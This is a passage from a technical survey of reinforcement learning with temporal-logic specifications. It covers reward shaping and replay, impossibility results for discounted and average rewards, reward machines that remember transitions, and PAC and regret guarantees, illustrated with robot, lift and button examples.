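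Several papers on omega-regular objectives use the term "reward shaping" more broadly. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) replaces a late reward with an earlier one. *Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Motion Planning with Temporal Logic* (Cai, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) derives rewards and discount factors from an automaton with several accepting sets. *Logic-based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the term for the scheme with two discount factors. The 1999 theorem does not cover these rewards, so each needs its own proof of faithfulness.

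### Tasks that never end

Potential-based shaping also leaves the average reward unchanged. Without discounting, the extra rewards over n steps add up to Φ(s_n) − Φ(s₀), and this sum divided by n goes to zero as n grows. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* (Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2020) uses this setting and derives the potential from a temporal logic formula. An action gets the highest potential if it leaves no chance of violating the formula. Other actions get a lower potential, which can depend, for example, on the distance from safe states.

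Because these potentials depend on actions, they no longer cancel for every policy. The shaping term uses the next state's potential for the best action there, so if a policy takes a different action, the difference between the two potentials remains in its return. The best policy for the shaped reward may therefore not be best for the original reward. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by changing the learner so that it adds Φ(s, a) back to its learned values before choosing an action.

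In shaping, the formula is only advice, and the best policy may violate it. In one experiment, a cleaning robot received the formula "always stay in the kitchen", although parts of the corridor also needed cleaning. The robot learned faster at first with shaping than without it, and eventually cleaned the corridor too. A robot that could not violate the formula never discovered the dirt in the corridor. On a cart-pole task, most runs without hints failed to keep the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. Shaping helped substantially, even when the formula gave the limit as 2 instead of 2.4.

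### Replaying experience instead of adding reward

A learner can also use the automaton without any extra reward. After each real step, it updates its table for every automaton state, as the fastest learners on the frozen lake did. This works because the automaton does not affect how the robot moves. Toro Icarte and colleagues call the method counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). Suppose the coffee robot enters the office empty-handed. Ordinary Q-learning records only that the step earned nothing. CRM also updates the entry for a robot with coffee, which would have earned 1 for the same step. By the time the robot finds the coffee, the table already contains a route to the office.

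The invented experiences have the correct transition probabilities, so Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof still applies. Replay doesn't require setting potentials to zero or matching a second discount factor, but like shaping, it preserves any error in the reward.

Replay can make a large difference. In one test, a simulated cheetah-like robot received a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points. With CRM it completed nine laps per 1,000-step episode on average, while the same algorithm without CRM was no better than random after 30 million steps. A hierarchical method, which trains a separate policy for each subgoal and gives it a bonus on arrival, completed about six laps. Each policy drove the robot at full speed towards its own target and overshot it, because the bonus did not depend on what came next.

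CRM's extra updates take computing time, and they help only if the real step would have been useful in some other machine state. In a second test, the robot had to pass a series of markers and earned a reward only at the last one. Far from that marker, no machine state would have produced a reward. CRM reached the end in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable, while the hierarchical method needed fewer than 90.

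*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by changing the goal as well as the automaton state. It combines CRM with hindsight experience replay, which treats a place the robot happened to reach as if it had been the target. If the robot should have picked up a box at one position but stopped at another, it gets a successful example for the second position. This requires formulas that contain the target's coordinates, such as "within distance r of (x, y)", instead of a plain label like "at the box". The paper therefore uses a richer logic for finite runs, in which basic statements can be arithmetic conditions. In its continuous-control experiments, the combination did better than CRM alone on tasks with complex goals.

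## Translating specifications into discounted and average rewards

Shaping and replay speed up learning but don't correct errors in the original reward, so the guarantee still depends on it. Most of the faithful rewards so far have a parameter, such as a penalty or a discount factor, whose safe value depends on the environment's transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues asked whether a designer can avoid this dependence by fixing in advance a reward that is faithful for every choice of probabilities. This is impossible with discounted reward, even for the task "eventually reach the goal". It is possible with average reward, but the reward needs a very large memory.

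### A gamble against a slow certainty

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 when it reaches its goal and 0 otherwise. It can gamble, which takes it to the goal immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it stuck forever, or it can wait for a lift, which comes with probability 0.001 at each step and takes it to the goal. If it keeps waiting, it will reach the goal with probability 1, so waiting is the optimal policy for the specification "eventually reach the goal".

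The gamble is worth 0.9 at every discount factor. If the lift comes with probability q per step, waiting is worth

$$\frac{q}{1-\gamma(1-q)}$$

| Discount factor | q = 0.001 | q = 0.0001 | q = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.9999 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.99999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

At a discount factor γ of 0.99, the gamble earns ten times as much as waiting. Raising γ to 0.9999 puts waiting slightly ahead, but the gamble leads again if the lift comes a tenth as often. Waiting earns more only if 1 − γ is below about q/9, where q is the probability that the lift arrives at each step, so for any fixed discount factor the gamble earns more if the lift is slow enough.

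### Why no discounted reward works everywhere

Alur and colleagues proved that no cleverer reward works, including one that also rewards the robot for waiting. Their theorem covers every reward machine with discounting, and even rewards that depend on the whole history in ways no finite machine could compute.

The proof uses the same kind of choice and compares two buildings. In the first, the gamble always succeeds and the lift never comes. Only the gamble reaches the goal, so a faithful reward must give it a return higher than that of endless waiting by some margin ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, the rewards after the first t steps add at most γᵗ/(1 − γ) to a return, which is less than ε/2 once t is large enough. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, t must be at least 528.

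In the second building, the lift comes so rarely that the robot is almost certainly still waiting after t steps, and the gamble fails with a tiny probability. Together these differences change the returns by less than the margin, so the gamble still has the higher return. But only waiting now reaches the goal with probability one. A bonus for waiting cannot fix this, because one large enough to work in the second building would also make waiting the best policy in the first, where the lift never comes.

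The argument also works for safety, where an accident that is certain but distant looks almost the same as no accident. It still applies if the discount factor varies between states, as long as it is below one in every state.

A deadline removes the obstacle. For "reach the goal within 500 steps", a machine can count steps and give a reward of 1 at step 500 if the robot has reached the goal. Every policy's return is then its probability of success times γ⁵⁰⁰, so the reward is faithful at any discount factor. However, the deadline also changes the task. With the original lift, waiting succeeds within 500 steps only 39% of the time, so the gamble becomes the right choice. The tutorial by Jothimurugan and colleagues treats the two cases separately, covering fundamental limits for infinite-horizon specifications and practical methods for finite-horizon ones.

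Alur and colleagues' theorem is compatible with the finite-penalty theorem and with random endings governed by ζ. Those results fix an environment and show that some penalty, or some ζ, is large enough for it, whereas Alur and colleagues fix the reward and find an environment in which it fails. Similarly, each building in the lift example has its own threshold, and waiting is best at every discount factor between that threshold and one. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a policy with this property "Blackwell optimal", which is the standard term. The paper uses this criterion because lower discount factors can favour policies that finish sooner but are less likely to succeed.

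*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) studies the related question of whether a reward can express a given task in any environment. But it treats the discount factor as part of the environment and defines tasks as sets or rankings of policies and runs instead of formulas.

Ending a run at random changes the environment as well as the reward. Alur and colleagues define a class of such changes that a program can simulate without knowing the transition probabilities. In 2021 they knew of no method in this class that handled all of LTL without a parameter that depends on those probabilities. They also proved that a stronger guarantee is impossible for discounted reward. If each simulated step uses a bounded number of real steps, no method can ensure, for safety tasks in every environment, that policies close enough to the best reward are also close to the best satisfaction probability.

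### Average reward and its limits

Under average reward, reaching a goal needs only a two-state machine. It gives a reward of 0 before the robot arrives and 1 at every step afterwards. A run that arrives has a long-run average of 1 however long it took, and any other run has an average of 0, so a policy's average reward equals its probability of satisfying the specification. In the lift example, the gamble has an average reward of 0.9, and waiting has an average reward of 1 for every q above zero. For safety, the machine gives a reward of 1 per step until the first violation and 0 from then on. Neither machine has a parameter to tune. However, a policy that arrives in ten steps gets the same average reward as one that takes ten million.

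Some tasks need the reward machine's memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. At each step, the car can stay on the road or drive to the station, from which it then returns. If the reward depends only on the current step, a car that refuels once and then stays on the road has the same average reward as a car that never refuels, because a single visit does not change the long-run average. So if the first policy is optimal, the second is too, although it never satisfies the specification. Knowing the transition probabilities would not help, since nothing in this example is random. A three-state reward machine solves the problem by tracking whether the car has made zero, one or more than one visit, and it gives a reward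 of 1 per step only while the count is one.

Even a machine with memory fails for "infinitely often" if it reads only labels. Suppose a robot must keep recharging forever. It can take a ramp that leads with probability 0.9 to a depot, where it charges at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. It can also wait in the hall for a shared charger, which becomes free once every 10,000 steps on average, charge for one step and resume waiting. Waiting satisfies the specification with probability one.

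If the machine gives a reward of 1 per charge, the average reward is 0.9 for the ramp and about 0.0001 for waiting. This is the counting error again. The designer could add a timer so that the machine gives a reward of 1 at each of the 100 steps after a charge, which would raise the average for waiting to about 0.01. A timer of 100,000 steps would be long enough for this charger, but not for one that is free once in ten million steps.

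Alur and colleagues proved that every finite machine of this kind has such a weakness. If the robot never charges, the machine must eventually repeat a cycle of states, and this cycle has some average reward. If the robot keeps charging forever, the machine also settles into a cycle. The average reward must be higher for charging than for never charging, or the reward would be wrong in a building where the robot can choose between them. But if charges are rare enough, waiting earns hardly more than never charging, and a ramp that almost always works earns more than waiting.

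Their theorem assumes that the designer fixes the machine before knowing the environment's states and actions. It left open whether a machine could be faithful if it were built for known states and actions but unknown probabilities. Le and colleagues showed that such a machine still needs memory. Suppose the reward in the charging example depends only on the current state, action and next state. A step at the depot must then earn more than a step of waiting, because the reward must also work in the building where the shared charger is never free. When the charger is only rarely free, almost every step of waiting is unsuccessful, so a nearly safe ramp again earns more than waiting.

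### A reward machine that remembers transitions

Le and colleagues then constructed a faithful reward machine for every omega-regular objective, using average reward. The construction works because the transition probabilities never change. If waiting in the hall has led to a free charger once, a robot that keeps waiting there is certain to get another. The machine has to read states, not only labels, to recognise that the robot is waiting in the same hall.

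A simpler version of the construction assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. It uses the product of the environment and a deterministic Rabin automaton. An end component is a set of product states, with a choice of actions for each, in which the robot can stay forever and reach any state from any other. Almost every run eventually settles in an end component and visits every state in it infinitely often. The component is accepting if, for some Rabin pair, it contains a good state and no bad ones, and in that case the run satisfies the specification.

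A reward of 1 for every step in an accepting component is not faithful. Suppose a robot must keep returning to the station, and can either stand still in the hall or drive to the station and back. The hall and the station form an accepting component, so a robot that stands in the hall forever would receive the maximum reward.

Le and colleagues therefore select accepting components that have exactly one permitted action per state, and they prove that every accepting component contains such a component. In the example, the permitted action in the hall is to drive. The machine gives a reward of 1 at each step in a selected component. If the robot takes any other action there, the machine moves to a state where it gives no reward from then on. A robot that stands still once and then drives back and forth forever receives no reward, although it satisfies the specification. This does not violate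 faithfulness, which concerns only the policies with the highest reward.

Every run now has an average reward of 0 or 1, and almost every run with an average of 1 satisfies the specification, so a policy's average reward is at most its satisfaction probability. The maximum average reward equals the maximum satisfaction probability, because any policy can be turned into one whose average reward is at least the original policy's satisfaction probability. The new policy follows the original until it reaches a selected component, and then takes only permitted actions. Any policy that maximizes average reward therefore also maximizes satisfaction probability.

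The full construction does not assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible. Its machine stores three things:

- the current state of the automaton
- the set of product transitions that the robot has taken so far
- a flag that is up or down

The machine computes the selected components as if the transitions in its set were the only possible ones. It gives a reward of 1 at each step in such a component while the flag is set. An action that is not permitted clears the flag, and any new transition sets it again.

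At first, the machine may reward the robot for staying in a component that has an exit the robot has not yet taken. But a robot that stays there repeats the same actions forever, so it eventually takes every exit. The machine therefore gives incorrect rewards for only a finite time, which does not affect the long-run average. Discounting would give these early mistakes the most weight.

In the charging example, waiting receives no reward until the shared charger has been free once. Soon after the robot has charged and returned, the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step, including steps without a charge. Waiting then has an average reward of 1, compared with 0.9 for the ramp, no matter how rarely the charger is free. If the charger is never free, waiting receives no reward.

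The construction also has the stronger property that a policy within ε of the best average reward is within ε of the best satisfaction probability, which is impossible with discounting.

The drawback is the machine's size. With four places, two actions and a two-state automaton, there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 64 conceivable transitions, and therefore 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) possible sets of them. A single run can enlarge the set at most 64 times, but a learner's table needs separate entries for every set the learner encounters. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton.

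### Learning in the limit

A faithful reward is useful only if some algorithm can maximise it. Average-reward algorithms usually assume that the robot can get from any state to any other, but reward machines tend to break this assumption. For example, the petrol-station machine can never go back from "more than one visit" to "one visit". Le and colleagues gave what they describe as the first convergence proof for average reward that does not need this assumption.

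Their algorithm works in rounds. Round k runs an ordinary learner for discounted reward that has a PAC guarantee, with these settings:

$$\gamma_k=1-\frac1k,\qquad \varepsilon_k=\frac1k,\qquad \delta_k=\frac1{k^2}$$

Suppose a policy's average reward is Δ below the best. In round k, its discounted return is kΔ below the best, give or take a constant. This shortfall grows with k while the tolerance ε shrinks, so the policy eventually fails to qualify. Only finitely many deterministic policies choose actions from the current state alone, so from some round on, only those with the best average reward qualify. The learner misses its tolerance in round k with probability at most 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many rounds fail. Combined with the reward machine, this gives a learner that is optimal in the limit for every omega-regular objective,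 which Alur and colleagues had listed as an open problem.

With the two-state machine for the lift example, the algorithm can choose the gamble until about round 9,000 if the lift comes with probability 0.001 per step, and until about round 90,000 if the probability is 0.0001. The designer doesn't have to know these numbers, because the discount factor keeps rising, but can't tell from the output whether training has passed the critical round.

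The proof needs the learner to output deterministic policies, although the paper's lemma also allows random ones. Suppose that in round k, a policy in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step moves to a dead end with probability 1/k³ at each step. This lowers its discounted return by less than 1/k, so the policy qualifies. But its average reward is zero, because it is certain to reach the dead end eventually. A designer can avoid this problem by using a learner that returns only deterministic policies.

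Researchers are still studying multichain environments, in which a run can get trapped in one of several parts. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) approaches them by hierarchical decomposition.

### Learning without resets

Unlike the learners discussed so far, which can return to the start whenever an episode ends, some robots must learn during a single uninterrupted run. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi and colleagues developed a model-free method for this setting. It has the same two restrictions as their method for ranking a specification above an average reward.

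The environment must be communicating, meaning that every state can be reached from every other. The specification must be an "absolute liveness" property, meaning that a satisfying run still satisfies it after any finite stretch of behaviour is added to the start. The highest achievable probability of satisfying the specification is then either 0 or 1.

Even in a communicating environment, the product can contain traps. For example, the specification "from some point on, always stay in the light, or from some point on, always stay in the dark" has an automaton that guesses which half will hold. A wrong guess can be undone only by starting a new episode.

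Kazemi and colleagues therefore add an action that returns the automaton to its initial state and leaves the robot where it is. This is safe for absolute liveness properties, because everything before the last reset is a finite prefix that cannot cause a violation. An accepting transition gets a reward of 1, a reset gets a negative reward c, and everything else gets 0. Because the product is now communicating, counting accepting transitions is safe as long as the best policy does not keep resetting.

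How negative c must be again depends on the environment. Suppose a policy resets once every 1,000 steps and takes accepting transitions at all other steps. Its average reward is (999 + c)/1,000, which is negative only if c is below −999. In general, the proof requires c to be below −1/p, where p is a lower bound on the reset frequency of any policy that keeps resetting. The guarantee also covers only policies that choose actions based only on the current product state. For "eventually stay at the station", a robot could stay for one step, leave and reset, then stay for two steps, and so on with ever longer stays. Its average reward approaches that of a robot that stays forever, but it never satisfies the specification.

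The learning algorithm is Differential Q-learning, which replaces discounting with a running estimate r̄ of the average reward:

$$\delta=r-\bar r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),\qquad Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\delta,\qquad \bar r\leftarrow\bar r+\eta\alpha\delta$$

Here η is a positive constant. Convergence requires the product to be communicating and its Bellman equation to have a unique solution up to an additive constant. It also requires conditions on learning rates and repeated updates like those of Watkins and Dayan, and no state-action pair may fall arbitrarily far behind the others in number of updates.

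Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with two older ones, one using random endings and the other using two discount factors, on ten environments. In the first test, they never reset the environment. They trained each method on each environment with 200 random combinations of settings, for ten million steps per combination. In every environment, their method found a policy with satisfaction probability one under at least some settings. In many of the environments, the older methods found no such policy under any of the settings tried, which is unsurprising because they were designed for training in episodes.

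In a second test, the older methods could use episodes, and the researchers tuned all methods by hand. The table gives the learning times in seconds for five of the ten environments.

| Environment | Product states | New method, no resets | Random endings | Two discount factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| windy | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
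| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

Across all ten environments, the new method was faster than both other methods on three and slower than both on three, including the two largest. A reset reward of −1 was enough in eight environments. One needed −2, and "adverse" needed −150. The engineers could find these values because they could use a model checker to test whether the learned policy was optimal.

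The version that ranks an ordinary reward below the specification was also tested on seven tasks. All learned policies satisfied the specification with probability one. The average reward was within 0.004 of the optimum on six tasks and 0.1 below it on the seventh.

### Optimal after an unknown number of stages

Palasamudram and colleagues directly learn the probability of reaching a goal, without using rewards. PAC learning becomes possible given a lower bound on the smallest non-zero transition probability. Their algorithm isn't given this bound, so it starts with a guess and lowers it at each stage.

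In stage k, the algorithm assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ, and it sets its tolerance and permitted failure probability to the same value. It then simulates many runs, adds the outcomes to its counts and estimates the transition probabilities cautiously. After merging loops, as Chang and Bansal do, it derives a policy from its bounds on the chance of reaching the goal.

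Early stages may rest on a false assumption. For the lift that comes once in 1,000 steps, the assumption first holds in stage 10, where the guess is 1/1,024. From then on, each stage yields a policy within the tolerance, except with the permitted failure probability. Such a policy is exactly optimal if the tolerance is also smaller than the gap between the best deterministic policy and the next best. That gap is 0.1 here, so the tolerance is already small enough by stage 4. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one, every policy after some finite stage is optimal.

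The algorithm cannot announce that stage, because it knows neither the smallest probability nor the gap. Palasamudram and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap,

$$(2D)^{-2|A||S|}\cdot 2^{-2|S|}$$

where D is the largest common denominator that the transition probabilities of any single action require. For four states, two actions and probabilities in whole hundredths, the bound is about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁰, and the tolerance does not fall below it until stage 131. The number of simulations in the proof is also impractical. It relies on a lower bound for the chance that a single run includes the rarest transition. In stage 10 of the same small environment, if the learner explores at random 10% of the time, this bound is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸.

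The implementation makes practical adjustments and does far better than these bounds suggest. Palasamudram and colleagues tested it on nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each and up to 36 hours on one processor core. The learned policy's success probability settled at a median of stage 2 and an average of stage 2.3. The result for the Zeroconf benchmark is trivial because no policy can reach the goal, so all policies are optimal.

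On Dining Philosophers, a benchmark about processes that share resources, the policy was optimal by stage 2, but the lower and upper bounds began to converge only around stage 16. An engineer relying on the bounds would have had to keep training long after the policy was optimal.

The theorem by Le and colleagues states that the values of the learned policies approach the optimum and that the policies are exactly optimal from some round on. Palasamudram and colleagues credit it with only the first result and describe their own guarantee as stronger. Their newer work does add an implementation, and it ties the critical stage to two properties of the environment instead of a discount factor.

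Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm takes the set of goal states as given. For a general omega-regular objective, the goal would be the set of product states from which some policy succeeds with probability one. That set depends only on which transitions are possible, but a learner would first have to discover those transitions. The algorithm also builds a model of the environment, and they leave a model-free version to future work.

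## Two environments that no finite amount of data can tell apart

Learners that are optimal in the limit give no signal when their policy has become good. An engineer with a limited training budget therefore needs a probably-approximately-correct (PAC) guarantee, which means that after N steps, with N known before training, the policy is within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted reward, but for most specifications none can exist, whatever reward is used.

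### Two buttons

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved this in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* with a pair of environments. Suppose a robot has a red button and a blue button, and its task is to reach a goal eventually. In the first environment, each press of the red button takes the robot to the goal with probability p, and each press of the blue button drops it into a pit with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. In the second environment, the buttons' effects are swapped. In either environment, a robot that always presses the correct button reaches the goal with probability one.

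Until a press has an effect, the two buildings produce the same observations with the same probabilities. If p is one in a billion and the learner trains for a million steps, it sees an informative event in about 0.1% of training runs and has to guess in the rest.

For any policy the learner outputs, the probabilities of reaching the goal in the two buildings add up to one, because each press that ends the wait leads to the goal in one building and to the pit in the other. A policy can therefore be near-optimal in at most one building when ε is below one half. Pressing both buttons equally often succeeds half the time in each building, so it is near-optimal in neither. Without an informative event, the learner's chance of outputting a good policy is thus at most one half in at least one building. The table shows the consequences when p is one in a billion.

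| Training steps | Chance of an informative event | Highest success rate a learner can guarantee in both buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| 1 billion | 63% | 82% |
| 1.6 billion | 80% | 90% |
| 10 billion | 99.995% | 99.998% |

In general, the number of steps must satisfy

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For δ below one half, this bound grows without limit as p approaches zero, so any number of steps fixed in advance is too small for some pair of buildings. Ten billion steps are plenty for the cases in the table, but if p is one in a trillion, they have only a 1% chance of containing an informative event.

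The proof covers every reward in the earlier sections and any that might be invented later, because a training program computes its rewards from the transitions it has observed, the specification and perhaps some random draws, and all of these are the same in both buildings until a button works. It also covers learners that use the formula directly or build a model. Yang and colleagues even let the learner sample any action in any state, without having to reach that state first.

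### Which specifications allow a guarantee

The full theorem covers every LTL formula. A PAC guarantee is possible exactly when there is a fixed number of steps H after which every run has satisfied or violated the formula for good. "Reach the goal within 500 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the goal", "never enter the lane" and "keep returning to the station" do not.

Yang and colleagues extend the result to every other formula without such an H by showing that each one has a run whose outcome is never settled. For example, a robot that has returned to the station a thousand times is still satisfying its task, but it could leave on the next lap and never come back. The researchers use such a run to construct a new pair of buildings. In both, the robot repeats its laps, and each lap has probability p of locking it into an ending that either satisfies or violates the formula.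 The buildings differ in which action leads to which ending.

Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications. They used their own variant of the PAC definition, in which N limits how many bad policies the learner outputs. Their proof can be illustrated with a robot that must never meet a forklift and may either stay in aisle A or move permanently to aisle B. In one building, forklifts enter only A, with a tiny probability per step. In another, they enter only B, and a third building has no forklifts.

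Suppose the learner trains in the third building and outputs 2N + 1 policies. Each policy is bad in at least one of the first two buildings, so more than N are bad in one of them. But if forklifts are rare enough, training in that building would most likely have produced the same observations, and so the same policies. The learner would therefore output more than N bad policies there too often to keep the guarantee. Alur and colleagues attribute this to how sensitive safety specifications are to tiny changes in the transition probabilities.

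Yang and colleagues point out that this result concerns safety specifications as a class, so its proof needs only one unlearnable example. Their own result applies to each formula separately, so it gives an exact boundary between learnable and unlearnable formulas.

### Fifteen learners in the button room

Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing algorithms need more samples when transitions are rarer. They combined three learning algorithms (Q-learning, Double Q-learning and SARSA) with five reward schemes. One scheme gives a reward for each accepting transition, three are the ζ-based schemes of Hahn and colleagues, and one is the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, which uses two discount factors.

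Yang and colleagues trained each of the 15 combinations in the button room, using five values of p between 0.1 and 0.001 and 21 training lengths between 10 and 100,000 steps. For each setting, they repeated training until they could estimate the probability of learning a policy within 0.1 of the optimum with a standard deviation of at most 0.01. A second environment was a grid with trap cells, where the robot had a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 of staying put instead of moving.

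For each p, the probability of a good policy rose from near zero to near one as training grew longer, and the rise came later when p was smaller. The theoretical minimum for a 90% success rate is 16 steps at p = 0.1 and 1,609 at p = 0.001. An engineer who doesn't know p cannot tell which curve applies. Only the theorem rules out a better algorithm, but the experiments show that the dependence on p already matters at ordinary probabilities.

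### Knowing something about the environment

The theorem requires a single N for all environments with a given number of states and actions. An engineer who can exclude some environments can get a guarantee for the rest.

The most common assumption is a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities. If every possible outcome of an action has a probability of at least 0.001, then 4,603 tries reveal any particular outcome with 99% confidence. In the button room, that is enough to tell the two environments apart with the same confidence. In larger environments, a run may need many unlikely steps in a row, so even with the lower bound, the sample bounds can grow exponentially with the number of states.

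Knowing which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are, solves the original puzzle at once, since only one button can lead to the goal. It is not enough if either button can lead to either place. Suppose that when the right one works, it leads to the goal nine times out of ten, while the wrong one leads there one time in ten. The two buildings then have the same possible transitions, and the learner must again wait for rare events. Knowing the possible transitions still provides a valid stopping rule. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) describes earlier work that uses either kind of knowledge to build an algorithm that can stop at any time and report how good its result is, but without a sample bound.

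Other methods assume a time scale directly. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses the recurrence time T. With probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps has entered a final set of states that it never leaves and has visited every state in that set twice. By then, the run has already visited every state it can reach in the future. T is the largest such time over all policies that choose actions based only on the current state.

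Given T, the algorithm estimates transition probabilities and plans with them. It treats any action that it has tried too few times as if it led straight to success, so the planned policy seeks out unfamiliar actions. It stops when no such action is within reach in T steps. The number of steps with a policy more than 9ε below the optimum grows, up to logarithmic factors, at most like

$$\frac{|S|^3\,|A|\,T^3}{\varepsilon^4}$$

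Perez and colleagues tested the method on a grid where the robot had to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and four actions, and the recurrence time T was 19. With ε = 0.05, the theorem requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state and guarantees a policy within 6ε = 0.3 of the best satisfaction probability. Training took about 40 minutes, and every observed run produced an optimal policy, so the theorem's bounds are evidently far too conservative here. The recurrence time matters even more, because an engineer who knew only that the smallest transition probability was 0.2 would have to use the paper's general bound on T, which is about 22 billion instead of 19.

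Asadi and colleagues use a different time scale for reaching a goal, the expected conditional distance L. With a single decision-maker, L is the average number of steps in runs that reach the goal, under the fastest optimal policy. In the button room, L is 1/p. Given L, the learner can replace "eventually" with a deadline of 2(L + 1)/ε steps and lose at most ε/2 in success probability, because few successful runs take much longer than average.

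Their paper covers games in which an opponent tries to keep the player from the goal, and it gives the first polynomial sample bound for two learners that share neither information nor an algorithm. Defining L is harder in a game. In their example, the opponent can end the game at once, which lets the player reach the goal with probability 0.8, or stall, which takes the player there with probability 0.001 per step. Stalling looks better for the opponent over 100 steps, but the player is then certain to reach the goal eventually. Five simpler definitions of L give a distance of at most 2 here, which would suggest far too short a deadline. The paper's definition gives 1,001. Up to a logarithmic factor, the bound is proportional to |S|³|A|L⁷/ε¹⁰. For L = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, L⁷/ε¹⁰ alone is 10³¹.

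All these guarantees depend on the assumption being true. If an engineer declares a minimum probability of 0.001 and forklifts enter an aisle once in a billion steps, the learner will classify the aisle as safe, and nothing in the training data will contradict it.

### Regret

A PAC guarantee concerns the policy at the end of training. Regret measures what the learner loses along the way. If v* is the best satisfaction probability and v_k is that of the policy in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

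$$R(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(v^{*}-v_k)$$

An algorithm is "regret-free" if R(K)/K, the average loss per episode, goes to zero. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) gave the first such algorithm for LTL. It needs a lower bound on the transition probabilities. In each episode, it picks the most favourable model consistent with the data, follows the best policy for that model, and stops at a deadline that it recalculates each time. Regret grows roughly like √K, so the average loss shrinks roughly like 1/√K, and an engineer can stop training when the calculated bound on the average loss is small enough.

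The constants in the bound are large. With ten states, two actions and δ = 0.1, the bound is no tighter than the trivial limit of one unit of loss per episode until about 300 million episodes have passed, even if no deadline exceeds 100 steps. The paper's worst-case limit on the deadlines grows exponentially with the number of states. In a grid-world test, the algorithm converged in fewer episodes than that of Perez and colleagues.

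The main algorithm handles tasks of the form "reach these states and avoid those". To extend it to all of LTL, Majumdar and colleagues first learn which transitions are possible, and then mark as goals or failures the largest sets of product states that the robot cannot leave. As written, this step is too coarse. Suppose the task is "from some point on, stay at the station", and the robot can get from any place in the building to any other. The whole building then forms one such set. Because the set contains steps away from the station, the method marks it as a failure, although the robot could stay at the station. Looking for smaller sets within it would repair the method without requiring further knowledge.

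### Changing the objective

The other way to regain a guarantee is to weaken the specification. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, many approaches use finite variants of LTL because infinite-horizon properties are hard to learn. With a deadline of H steps, known algorithms need a number of samples that grows at most as the fourth power of H. In the worst case, the size of the automaton that checks the formula is doubly exponential in the formula's length.

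Discounted versions of the logic replace the fixed deadline with a random one. In geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017, each operator expires at a random time. If "eventually reach the goal" has an expiry probability of 0.1, the robot has ten steps on average. Like a discount factor, the random deadline can change which policy is best. In the lift example, it makes the gamble better than waiting unless the expiry probability is very small.

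Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, identified what such objectives have in common. An objective that assigns a score to each run is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Discounted reward has this property. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the rewards after step 688 add at most 0.1 to the score. The objective "eventually reach the goal" does not have it, because two runs can agree for any number of steps and still have scores of 0 and 1.

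Yang and colleagues prove that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. If a program can also compute the score to any desired accuracy, the learner can be a program. The proof cuts off each run at step H and treats every possible history as a separate state. With four places and two actions, the 688 steps above would give about 10⁶²¹ histories, so the theorem shows that a finite bound exists, not that learning is practical. Uniform continuity is sufficient for PAC-learnability but not necessary.

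The result applies to reward machines with discounting, to geometric LTL, and to the two discount factors of Bozkurt and colleagues at any fixed values below one. But the guarantee covers the return, not the probability of satisfying the specification. For example, with the 2019 discount factors, the policy that stops after 1,000 accepting visits has a higher return than the one that keeps making them, so a PAC learner choosing between the two will, with high probability, output the one that violates the specification.

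The two results by Yang and colleagues together limit what any reward can achieve for a specification without a deadline. Suppose a learner could come close to the best reward after a number of steps known in advance, and coming within a margin known in advance of the best reward ensured a nearly best satisfaction probability. The specification would then be PAC-learnable, which the theorem rules out. Every reward must therefore lack at least one of these two properties. With discounted rewards whose parameters are fixed, no margin known in advance ensures a nearly best satisfaction probability. The average-reward machine of Le and colleagues does provide such a margin, so a learner cannot be guaranteed to come close to its best reward after a number of steps known in advance, and their learner is optimal only in the limit.

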